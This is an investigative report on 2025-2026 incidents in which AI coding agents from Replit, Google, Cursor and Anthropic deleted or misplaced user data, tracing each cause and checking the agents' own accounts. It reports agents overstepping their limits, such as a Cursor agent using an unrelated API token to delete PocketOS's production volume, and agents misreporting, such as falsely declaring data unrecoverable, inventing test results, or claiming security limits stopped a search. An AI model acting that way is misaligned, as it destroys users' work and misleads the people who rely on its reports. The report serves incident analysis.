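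The statement about rollback would have been right a few months earlier, when Replit let users return their code to an older version, but not their data. On 16 May 2025 Replit (2025) announced a "time travel" feature and previews of old checkpoints. Days later Soto (2025), writing for Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, explained in *Replit App History* how these worked. Every checkpoint now captured the database along with the code, and rolling back restored both.

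A model that had learned about Replit from older material could easily have given Lemkin the old answer. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which is consistent with this. SFist reported that Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", but that term describes the error without explaining why it happened.

Outdated information cannot explain the statement that the agent had destroyed every version. Neon uses copy-on-write, so when data changes, it writes the new version separately and keeps the old one. Soto put the usual retention period at up to seven days. When a user rolls back, Replit gets a branch from Neon, which is a copy of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, and replaces the current database with it.

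A command that empties the tables therefore changes only the current version. To destroy the old versions, the agent would have had to delete them in Neon's own storage, and nothing in the published messages suggests that it tried. It most likely inferred from the empty tables in the current version that the old versions had been destroyed too.

Replit's public documentation also contradicted the agent. According to the quick-start guide of the time, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, "as well as any database changes and AI conversation context".

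The false claim could have done lasting harm because of the seven-day limit. If Lemkin had believed it for another week, Neon might have discarded the last good version around 25 July. If he had kept working on the app in the meantime, a rollback would have erased that work too. He tried the rollback within about a day, and it worked.

Some of the press repeated the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered after Lemkin had stopped believing it. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the operation, and that "the AI's own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion". It cited Lemkin's screenshots as evidence, so these "logs" were apparently the agent's chat messages. Even a real log of what the agent ran could not have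 shown whether Neon still had the data.

### Who restored it

In his post about the recovery, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work" but didn't say who performed it. Fortune, which interviewed him, reported that he recovered the data "manually", and Gil wrote that Lemkin retrieved it himself. Vanlightly, a software engineer who blogs about data systems, wrote that Lemkin performed the rollback against the agent's advice. The magazine Fast Company, in an article based on an interview with Masad and excerpted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, stated that "Replit was able to recover Lemkin's data". SFist likewise reported that Replit had confirmed a restoration from backup.

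Lemkin probably ran the rollback himself. In his post, he named the built-in rollback, which the agent had told him would not work, and he wrote the post before Replit had commented publicly. In his statement on 20 July, Masad mentioned backups and a "one-click restore" but did not say that his staff had restored this database, though he had good reason to say so if they had. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Masad also said he had contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday 18 July, early enough for someone at Replit to have shown Lemkin how to run the rollback or run it for him.

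The two versions also differ less than they seem to. Even if Lemkin clicked the button, Replit's software restored the data using Neon's stored history, so a reporter could fairly say that Replit recovered it. Fortune's "manually" is the more misleading word if readers take it to mean that Lemkin re-entered 1,200 contacts by hand.

Nobody has published a comparison of the restored database with the original, so the claim that everything was recovered depends on Lemkin, who had good reason to complain if anything was missing. Heise online seems to contradict him by reporting that he lost about 100 hours of work, but that figure is probably the project's total time misreported as a loss. SaaStr and TechTarget both give 100 hours as the time he had spent on the whole project, and a rollback to a recent checkpoint would have preserved most of that work.

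### Whether Lemkin should have known better

The Stack called the affair a social media storm in a teacup and suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual. He also had good reason to check what the agent told him about backups, because by the night of the deletion he had spent days complaining that it invented people, reports and test results.

He later conceded some of this. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would not have trusted the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and that he would have found it was wrong if he had challenged it. He probably meant that he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone for good. Read literally, his words imply that the database was never deleted, which contradicts Masad.

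Replit marketed its service as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted it to people with no programming experience. These customers use the agent so that they don't need to know how databases work, and asking it how to recover from a disaster is an ordinary use of the product. The agent answered confidently about Replit's own service, and Masad acknowledged that Replit had not given it the documents it needed.

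The manual was also less clear than The Stack implied. The same passage of the quick-start guide describes a rollback as affecting "your entire development environment". Lemkin understood the database he had lost to be a production database, which most professional software keeps separate from development. Replit at the time used a single database for both. SaaStr admitted that it had never imagined this, and asked, "Our fault?" A careful reader who assumed the two were separate could have concluded from the passage that a rollback would not help.

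Replit had given users some reason to assume that their development and production databases were separate. An earlier Replit post, which Soto had linked to in May, introduced separate databases for the two, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. But after the incident, Replit announced that "until now, Replit apps used a single database" for both, as quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur.

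Replit deserves more of the blame than Lemkin. It knew that its databases were shared and that rollback covered them, but it put an agent without that information between the customer and the recovery tools. Lemkin could have found the right answer sooner, and the rollback button was worth trying whatever the agent said. To his credit, he ignored the agent and tried the rollback anyway, as maxbond noted in the Hacker News thread.

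### What Replit promised

Masad announced most of the fixes on 20 July, and Replit described them further in blog posts over the following days. The main fix was to give each app separate databases for development and production, so that an agent experimenting with the code could not reach live data. According to Plushcap's summary of the launch, *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, this began as a beta for new apps, with other users to follow. Existing customers would not have to do anything, according to heise online. Masad added that staging environments, where developers try out a release before customers see it, were "in the works".

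Separate databases would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss whichever command caused it, so Replit could choose this fix without knowing what had happened. Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database at all.

Replit said it would force the agent to search the company's documentation before answering questions about the product. This directly addresses the false statement about rollback. It would help less with a statement like "I destroyed all database versions", which is about one particular database. To check that, the agent would have to look at the list of stored versions, and Masad's announcement did not mention giving it that ability.

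SaaStr also credited Replit with strengthening its checkpoints to capture the database and the conversation as well as the code. Soto had described checkpoints with all of those contents in May. Lemkin already had the feature but lacked accurate information about it, although Replit did promise to make restoring easier.

In response to the complaints about code freezes, Masad promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit later released it as Plan Mode. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it was a real freeze, because a user who switches back to building has no more control than before. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!", and kept using the service.

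SaaStr also asked for audit trails that would record every decision, code change and deployment by an agent. Replit's July announcements did not include an audit trail that customers could inspect.

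## The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

Three days after Lemkin reported his empty database, another coding agent, Google's Gemini CLI, told its user Anuraag Gupta that his data was gone for good. Gemini CLI runs in a terminal on the user's own computer. Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying it out and asked it to move some files to a new folder. The files disappeared, and the agent called this an "irreversible failure". Gupta published a post titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files", and news sites reported a deletion.

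Gupta later found the files in the root of his C: drive, so Gemini CLI had not deleted them. He corrected his account in a comment on issue 4586, his report on Gemini CLI's public bug tracker, writing, "I should have searched my system more thoroughly." A commenter, suttontom, quoted the correction at the end of the Hacker News thread, below a long argument about what had destroyed the files.

Most people who tried to explain the loss did so before anyone knew where the files were. Their explanations differ on what should have been left on the disk, so Gupta's discovery can be used to test them.

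### The session

Gupta described himself as a "curious PM experimenting with vibe coding", according to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), and said he was not a developer. He started Gemini CLI in `claude-code-experiments`, a folder on his desktop where he had been testing Anthropic's Claude Code. He then asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files into "anuraag_xyz project".

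The steps below come from the parts of Gupta's post and session that commenters quoted and discussed on frontpage. In the commands, `..` means the folder one level up, which was the desktop.

| Step | What the agent did or said | What the terminal or the files showed |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the folder | It said it could not rename the directory it was in and would try a different approach. | |
| Create the new folder | It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` and carried on as if this had worked. | The terminal showed no error. |
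| Move the files | It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. | When the agent next read the project folder, the loose files were gone and the subfolders were still there. |
| Move the subfolders | It moved them with separate commands. | The project folder ended up empty, by the agent's account. |
| Find the files | It looked for the new folder and tried to reverse the moves. | The desktop held no file or folder with the new name. |

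A commenter called clippyplz pointed out that the subfolders stayed behind at first because `*` in the Windows `move` command matches files but not folders. This was normal behavior, although the agent seemed not to expect it.

The agent then wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically", and blamed its own "gross incompetence". It said that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the later moves as successful, and that those moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". It said that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and concluded that it had lost the data.

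Gupta wanted to know how a move could destroy files. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line, so he had worked out the technical part of his post with the help of AI, and he asked experts to correct it. He accepted the agent's claim that `mkdir` had failed. He then wrote that when the destination of a `move` doesn't exist, Windows gives the file the destination's name. The wildcard had supposedly made Windows do this to each file in turn, so each one overwrote the one before and only the last survived.

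### Three files and a missing folder

The mechanism in Gupta's post sounds plausible because it is partly true. Suppose someone tries to move `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` from their folder to `new`, a folder one level up that does not exist.

If the command moves only `a.txt`, both the Windows Command Prompt and Unix treat `new` as a new name for the file rather than a folder. The file moves up one level and is renamed `new`, with its contents intact. In a Unix test posted on frontpage, whilenot-dev moved one file to a destination that did not exist and got an exit status of zero.

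A single command can't give all three files the name `new`. A commenter called do_not_redeem tried this with Unix's `mv`, which failed with an error saying there was no such file or directory. According to layer8, the Command Prompt also fails, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file," and another commenter, Ukv, gave the same message.

| Command | Response when `new` does not exist | Where the files are afterwards |
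|---|---|---|
| Command Prompt: `move a.txt ..\new` | Success | `a.txt` is now a file called `new`, and the others have not moved |
| Command Prompt: `move a.txt ..\new\` | Error: cannot find the path | All three are where they started |
| Command Prompt: `move * ..\new` | Error: cannot move multiple files to a single file | All three are where they started |
| PowerShell: `Move-Item * ..\new` | Errors for `b.txt` and `c.txt` | `a.txt` is now a file called `new`, and the others have not moved |
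| Unix: `mv a.txt ../new` | Success | `a.txt` is now a file called `new`, and the others have not moved |
| Unix: `mv a.txt b.txt c.txt ../new` | Error: no such file or directory | All three are where they started |

The second row comes from a test by fireattack. If the destination ends in a backslash, Windows requires it to be a folder, and so reports an error instead of renaming the file.

PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, handles the wildcard differently. Its `Move-Item` command processes the files one at a time, so the first file takes the name `new` and the second fails because a file with that name already exists. If the user adds `-Force`, PowerShell replaces the existing file each time, and only the last of the three remains. The overwriting in Gupta's post can therefore happen on Windows, but with a different command and an option that Gemini CLI didn't use.

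It matters which of these programs ran the command, because in PowerShell `move` is another name for `Move-Item`. Gupta was apparently working in PowerShell, since AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a record of his "full powershell conversation". But according to the documentation of the time, *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI ran Windows commands through the Command Prompt (`cmd.exe /c`), whichever window it was running in.

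The Command Prompt can also overwrite files one after another when they are moved with separate commands. After `move a.txt ..\new`, the command `move b.txt ..\new` would replace the first file with the second. Windows normally asks for confirmation first, and fireattack posted an example. Layer8 noted that Windows doesn't ask when the command runs from a batch file, a stored list of commands, and wondered whether Gemini CLI worked that way. But `cmd.exe /c` runs a single command directly, so Windows should have asked.

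Gupta's post cited Microsoft's documentation for its account of `move`. Two commenters, magicalist and gerdesj, read the linked page and didn't find the behaviour the post described. Gupta also gave the renamed file's location as the current folder, but `..` would have put it one level up. A third commenter, crazygringo, tested this and concluded that Gupta had made a typing error.

One commenter, llm_nerd, disagreed about the wildcard, saying that Windows creates the missing folder when somebody moves several files to it and that this was "easily verified", but posted no output. layer8 and Ukv quoted the same specific error message, so they are more likely to be right.

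### What each explanation predicts

If the overwriting explanation were right, the desktop should have held one file called `anuraag_xyz project`, with the contents of whichever file was moved last. The desktop listing showed no such file, which clippyplz called "the smoking gun". The session Gupta had published therefore already contained good evidence against the explanation before he found anything.

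Some commenters correctly said that the wildcard move should have failed. That doesn't explain the loss either, because a failed move would have left the files in the project folder, and they were gone.

| Explanation | What should have been on the disk | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` failed and each file overwrote the last | One file called `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop | No such file, and the originals in the root of C: |
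| `mkdir` failed and the wildcard move was refused | All the loose files still in the project folder | Only subfolders in the project folder |
| `move` deleted the files because the destination was outside the project | No files anywhere | The files in the root of C: |
| `mkdir` created the folder somewhere else | All the files, intact, in the other place | The files in the root of C: |

The third explanation came from daxfohl, who first suggested that the move might have only partly completed. In a later comment on frontpage, daxfohl no longer saw how a move could delete the files, reasoned that they had to be somewhere, "Maybe root folder", and advised continuing to look. This was the best guess in the thread, and it required no special knowledge of Gemini CLI.

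Ukv came closest to the mechanism, proposing that `mkdir` had succeeded but that `..` had not pointed to the desktop. Ukv supposed that Gemini CLI was working from a link inside its own program folder, so `..` led to that folder instead. The details were wrong, since this would have put the files under `Program Files`, but the files had gone to a folder that the command did not seem to name.

The agent's explanation is hard to place in the table because it combined a claim about `mkdir` with an admission that it didn't know where the files had gone. The admission was correct. If the agent had stopped at "an unknown location", Gupta would have had a good reason to search the disk. But it went on to say the data was lost, which didn't follow from anything in the session.

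### Whether mkdir failed

Nearly every account of the incident starts with a failed `mkdir`. The evidence was that the new folder was missing from the desktop, which shows only that `mkdir` did not create a folder there.

The moves are better evidence, and they suggest that `mkdir` worked. The files did move, and the Command Prompt refuses to move several files to a destination that isn't a folder, so a folder must have existed there. If the project had contained only one loose file, Windows could have renamed it without a folder, but then a file with the new name should have been on the desktop. The agent also moved the subfolders, and Windows also renames a folder when its destination doesn't exist. As clippyplz put it, there "should have been SOMETHING there at the end of all of that moving".

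Another commenter, gwynforthewyn, suggested that `mkdir` had failed because Gemini CLI blocked commands from writing outside the project. But the same block should have stopped the moves, and the files ended up far outside the project.

So the agent was probably correct when it assumed, after `mkdir` and again after the moves, that the commands had worked. It was wrong only about where they had taken effect. Gupta's post identified the `mkdir` step as the point where "the hallucination began", and the agent later blamed itself for misreading failure as success. Agents do make that mistake, but this session probably contained no failure to misread until the agent went looking for the folder. In its confession, the agent retracted two true claims and falsely said that the loss was permanent.

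### How the files probably reached the root of the drive

Gupta's correction gives the location but not the cause, which was most likely the quotation marks around the folder's name. The command needed them because the name contains a space.

Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, and it passed each command to the Command Prompt as a single piece of text. *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (2026), a repair that GitHub's Copilot agent wrote for an unrelated program, describes a conflict between Node.js and the Command Prompt. Node.js puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a piece of text, but the Command Prompt treats that backslash as an ordinary character. A backslash at the start of a Windows path means the root of the current drive.

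Applied to Gupta's session, the conflict would work like this:

1. The model requests `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
2. Node.js puts the whole command in quotation marks and adds a backslash before each of the inner ones, which gives `"mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\""`.
3. The Command Prompt removes the outer pair and runs `mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`.
4. Without the remaining quotation marks, the path is `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`. It starts at the root of the drive, and going up one level from the root leads nowhere, so Windows creates `C:\anuraag_xyz project`.

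The `move` command contained the same quoted path, so Windows would have changed it the same way and put the files in that folder. This accounts for the missing error messages, the emptied project folder, the unchanged desktop and the place where Gupta found the files. It may also explain why the agent could not reverse the moves, because a full path in quotation marks, starting with `"C:\`, would have become one starting with `\C:\`, which is not a valid path.

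Step 4 also leaves a backslash at the end of the path. In fireattack's test, a destination ending in a backslash produced an error when the folder didn't exist. If the path did change in this way, the moves could have worked only if `mkdir` had already created the folder in the root.

This explanation is still an inference. It depends on the files having been in a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. In the comment that suttontom quoted, Gupta says that the files were in the root of C: but doesn't mention whether they were in that folder. A screenshot would confirm or refute the explanation. Anyone could also test it by installing the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI, having the agent create a folder with a space in its name one level up, and then looking in `C:\`.

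None of the tests in the Hacker News thread could have exposed the problem, because the commenters typed their commands straight into a terminal, where Node.js never altered them, and used short names such as `1` and `notexist` that don't need quotation marks. The example in Gupta's post had the same weakness, since it used `anuraag_xyz_project`, with an underscore where the real name had a space. That space probably caused the whole problem, though one commenter, furyofantares, who advised against spaces in folder names on principle, thought it "didn't contribute to any issues here".

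Gupta's agent was moving files. A later bug report, *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, shows that a similar mistake can do more damage when the agent is deleting them. An agent in the code editor Cursor tried to delete a folder called `US`, using a quoted name inside a longer quoted command, and instead deleted files across the user's D: drive. The agent pointed out that the log listed paths from the root of the drive, which a stray backslash before the quotation mark would explain.

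### What would have settled it at the time

The exit code of `mkdir` would have shown whether the command had "failed silently", as claimed. Gupta's post suggested that the many error codes `mkdir` can return might have confused the agent. As gwynforthewyn replied, programs don't normally need to tell them apart, because any code other than zero means failure. Gemini CLI's current documentation, *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, advises checking the exit code and two error fields to see whether a command worked. If the July 2025 version returned the same fields, the exit code was already in the agent's context window when it guessed that `mkdir` had failed.

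A zero would have shown that Windows had created a folder, but not where. The agent needed a directory listing to find the location. If it had run `dir ..` straight after `mkdir`, it would have seen no new folder on the desktop and could have stopped before moving anything. Listing the new folder by its quoted name would have been even more informative. Windows would have garbled that path too and listed the folder in the root, but `dir` prints the folder's full path at the top of its output, which would have revealed the mistake.

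After the files disappeared, the obvious check was to search the whole drive for one of them by name. The agent said its security constraints prevented this, but clippyplz, reading the session, noticed that it had just run shell commands that reached outside the project. Gemini CLI's tools for reading files may well have been limited to the project folder, but its shell commands were not, because otherwise the files could not have reached the root of the drive. The agent could probably have run the search itself, and Gupta certainly could have run it in the Windows file manager.

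This claim about the constraints was perhaps the most harmful part of the confession. The agent hadn't looked for the files but said it couldn't, and Gupta had no obvious reason to doubt what it said about its own permissions.

A disk image, which is a complete copy of everything on a disk, would have included Gupta's files, but he did not need one, or a copy from Gemini CLI's optional checkpoint feature, because the files were still on his disk in the wrong place. An image would have been worth making if the files had been overwritten, because it preserves whatever remains of deleted or replaced files before new data covers them. Windows can also keep a journal of changes to the disk that records when files were renamed and which folders they moved between. An investigator could have used such a journal to reconstruct the moves in order.

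### Recovery and blame

Gupta appears to have recovered everything. He reported no missing or damaged files after the search, and moving a file within one drive changes where it is listed but not its contents. Mashable described the code as experimental, so even losing it might not have done him much harm.

He blamed his slow discovery on "the gemini CLI responses and the subsequent 'analysis' by gemini and claude". After the confession, he had asked two models to explain the incident, and they described how the files had been destroyed without establishing that they had been. Their analysis took the failed `mkdir` from the confession, so it was not the independent support it appeared to be. The desktop listing already contradicted the mechanism they proposed.

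In the thread on frontpage, suttontom called Gupta technically incompetent and accused him of creating a false story. The story was false, but the accusation is unfair. Gupta said he was not a developer, disclosed that AI had helped write his analysis, asked for corrections, published the session so others could check it, and admitted his mistake when he found the files. He should have searched the drive before announcing a deletion, but the agent had falsely told him that there was nothing left to find.

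Another commenter, pmxi, partly blamed the request, because users are supposed to start such an agent in a project folder and keep its work inside, and Gupta had asked it to rename that folder and move files out of it. The advice is sensible, but the agent accepted the request without warning him about this. Moving files to a neighbouring folder is also an ordinary task that a tool with command-line access should be able to do.

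Gupta still considered the bug valid "from a user experience perspective", though much less severe. That seems too mild, because if the quotation marks were the cause, Gemini CLI was sending commands to folders that neither the user nor the model had named, and a delete command could have acted on the wrong folder in the same way.

### The correction that few people saw

The report of a deletion spread much further than the correction. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* passed on Mashable's article, and WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reported that the agent had permanently deleted Gupta's work. The AI Incident Database entry, whose only attached report is WinBuzzer's article, still describes the files as permanently deleted and says that the moves overwrote all but one of them. Its editor's note refers readers to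 issue 4586, where Gupta posted his correction.

*Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, accuses Gemini CLI of deleting a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" without permission and suggests that it targeted the folder because Claude is a competitor. The folder has the same name as Gupta's apart from a capital letter, so the post may be a secondhand account of the same incident. It could also describe a separate case, because the writer reports confronting Gemini about the deletion and asking whether it "hates Claude", and treats the answer as further evidence.

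There is no good evidence that Google answered Gupta. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes "irreversible data loss" and reports that Google issued urgent patches. But it combines Gupta's case with separate security flaws, in which Gemini CLI failed to check commands properly and could leak data without the user noticing, and the patches were apparently for those flaws. In his correction, Gupta thanked a user called amensel for "flagging this", but it is unclear from the quoted comment whether amensel worked for Google.

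## Destructive incidents from late 2025 through 2026

In July 2025, two agents wrongly told their users that data was permanently lost. Agents have since deleted a company's database, tens of thousands of project files and much of the contents of several hard drives. Most of them gave explanations afterwards, which were generally more accurate than those of the two earlier agents. They usually identified the action that did the damage, and one also identified the cause correctly. Their claims about recovery ranged from wrong to useful.

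Users wrote almost all of the original reports, on Reddit, X or a vendor's forum. Only one of the companies that held the data published a statement, and only one user published the stored command with some of its output.

### PocketOS and the missing backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. A little over a day later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the command and the agent's confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

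According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company hosting the database. It found an API token, which authorises requests, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume turned out to hold the production data.

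Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It said it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and that it should have asked first. It also quoted a standing rule against destructive git commands and said that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the rule mentioned.

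The agent's confession described the action correctly. Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the same request and confirms that Railway carried it out on a production volume. Railway received the request directly, so it didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

The guess about staging is harder to assess. The full session might show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it, but no log could show what it assumed. The confession ended with a list of failings, introduced by "I violated every principle I was given", but never mentioned the token. Crane needed to know about the token more urgently than about the broken rules, because another agent could use it in the same way until he revoked it.

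Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have created this token with narrower access. He had created it to add and remove custom domains, and he complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab writes that it was account-scoped, the broadest of four kinds of access that Railway offers. Railway is probably right that Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but it concedes that its token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

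Crane also believed the deletion had destroyed his backups. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and according to its documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. After 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything more.

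PocketOS had its data back two days later, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of it. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The request had also triggered a deletion of the customer's own backups, which made them "look unavailable in the UI". Direct observation is normally the best check on an agent's account, but it misled Crane here because he could see only what Railway's dashboard displayed.

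In its confession, the agent had called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". This was wrong, but Railway had told its customers much the same. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same `volumeDelete` request, and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the request performs an "immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period" and quoted the documentation. The thread doesn't show anyone checking the offsite copies before Railway's system closed it automatically.

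Replit's agent had contradicted its host's documentation, so a user who checked the documentation could have caught the error. But a PocketOS user who checked Railway's documentation would have reached the same false conclusion as the agent. Crane did well to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, regardless of what the documentation said.

Railway recovered PocketOS from a snapshot that it keeps in case someone deletes a whole volume, so the same rescue may not work for other deletions. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same help after a command inside the database had removed its tables. The reply called these "two very different scenarios". Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo the deletion of a volume for 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

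### Admissions that nobody asked for

Crane's agent confessed after he challenged it, and a model may simply agree when accused. Two other agents in 2026 reported damage without being asked, so their statements are better evidence.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had connected the agent directly to the database, which was hosted on Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems in the table structure. After several minutes of ordinary progress reports, it wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame.

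The project used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files that each describe one change. Prisma's `migrate diff` command can use a shadow database, a scratch database that Prisma empties and then rebuilds by replaying the migrations in order. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

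The tables that remained support this explanation. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, no longer existed afterwards. The project's outdated migrations didn't include those two, so a rebuild from them would not have recreated either table. Deleting only the rows would have left 22 empty tables, and dropping every table without rebuilding would have left none.

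The agent was therefore right about what had happened and about its own responsibility. Antipov does not make clear whether the agent or the developer traced the loss to the shadow database. The site lost data, including its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered some of it from backups and other places where it survived, but had to rebuild parts of the site. Antipov's article includes no statement from Supabase, so the whole account depends on the developer.

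Claude Code made a similar admission in September 2026, after deleting most of a Windows project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project as software for analysing historical stock-options data. Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* gives a fuller account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update it in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first.

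The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the live project's files at the other end, leaving the junctions themselves in place. Afterward, the agent wrote to the developer, in effect, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

News reports repeated two figures, 48,218 files and 103 seconds, and the file count is much better supported. The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. By the developer's analysis, 7,332 of these belonged to the old mirror, which the agent had meant to delete, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. Separating the two groups may have taken some care, because a file that the script reached through a junction could appear in the log under the mirror's path.

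The 103-second figure rests on the developer's word, and nobody has cited a record that supports it. Antipov attributes the figure to the developer, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took it from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. A rate of about 540 files a second is believable for a script, and the script's log may have included start and finish times, but those times haven't been produced.

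The script also damaged the folder where git, the project's version-control system, kept its history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK calls the history unrecoverable, and neither it nor Antipov reports that any files were recovered. Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The agent's short admission was correct but incomplete, and the explanation involving junctions comes from the developer's analysis.

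### Drive deletions and the exact command

Several agents on Windows tried to delete one folder but began deleting from the root of a drive instead. In one of the first cases to attract attention, Antigravity, Google's coding environment for agents, wiped a user's D: drive in late 2025. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* takes its title from the agent's apology, in which the agent accepted blame but gave the user nothing to check.

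Later accounts were more specific and usually blamed quotation marks. Gizmochina (2026) describes how this happened to someone who had asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders. The script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive, including project files. Suppose an agent wants to delete the folder `D:\work\old`:

1. In PowerShell, the agent writes `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\work\old\""`. The first part, `cmd /c`, passes the rest to the Command Prompt. There `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` stops Windows from asking for confirmation.
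2. The agent has put a backslash before each inner quotation mark, so that the mark will count as an ordinary character. PowerShell doesn't follow this convention, and it takes the first inner mark as the end of the text.
3. The Command Prompt then receives `rmdir /s /q \`, with the rest of the path cut off from it, and starts deleting at the root of the current drive.

A person who reads the command in step 1 sees the right folder and approves it. A related conflict probably caused Gupta's files to go missing, but in his case the software around the model added the backslashes. An investigator needs the exact command at each stage to tell whether the model or the software made the mistake.

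A Cursor user recovered most of this evidence after losing much of a C: drive, and published it in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. On 15 June 2026, the user asked the agent to move a project from the desktop to the D: drive. The move worked, but the agent then decided to delete the empty folder left on the desktop, and gave the command a harmless description. About an hour later, the user noticed the damage, suspected the move, and copied Cursor's data folders, which had survived. The user then reinstalled Windows that night because of work the next day.

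Days later, the user searched this copy with the help of another model, GLM-5.2, and found the command, with the quotation marks nested as in step 1. The post prints the command in three forms. One lacks the crucial backslashes, but the version from Cursor's command parser includes them. The path contained no spaces, so the agent hadn't needed the inner quotation marks.

The command's output is even stronger evidence. It was about 95 kilobytes long, mostly "access denied" errors for files under `\PROGRA~1\`, a short name for the Program Files folder. Deleting one empty folder on the desktop would not require access to those files.

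After reading this output, the agent wrote in Chinese, in the reasoning stored straight after the command, that `rmdir` had mistakenly deleted the root of C: because of a quotation-mark problem, and that the move had succeeded. All of this was correct. Cursor's staff confirmed that they already knew of this behaviour on Windows. The user found the agent's explanation only by searching the copied data, too late for it to help on the night of the incident.

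Some of the other evidence is weaker than the post suggests. The user reports that free space fell from about 400 to 200 gigabytes, but deleting files increases free space, so the user probably meant used space. The user also links two log entries about a deleted project folder to the command, which ran at 21:56. The entries, from 22:09 and 22:18, could come from a deletion that moved through the drive for 20 minutes or more, but they don't show which command caused it.

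Two checks that might have reassured the user could not have shown how much was deleted. The agent's command ended by testing whether the desktop folder still existed. That test would have returned "False" whether the command had removed only that folder or everything around it as well. Cursor also keeps a table of deleted files, but it covers only deletions the agent makes with Cursor's own file tool, so it contained nothing about this deletion.

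In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user reported losing games and an image-generation program from a D: drive and blamed broken quoting. Cursor's staff recognised the pattern and asked for the exact command and the conversation's identifier. The thread contains neither, so the explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

In Saw_Moe's *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Claude, running in Antigravity, confessed that the command `cmd /c "rd /s /q"` (`rd` is another name for `rmdir`) "went rogue" and deleted a web app's source code. The confession quotes the command without the folder it was supposed to delete, so it doesn't show what went wrong.

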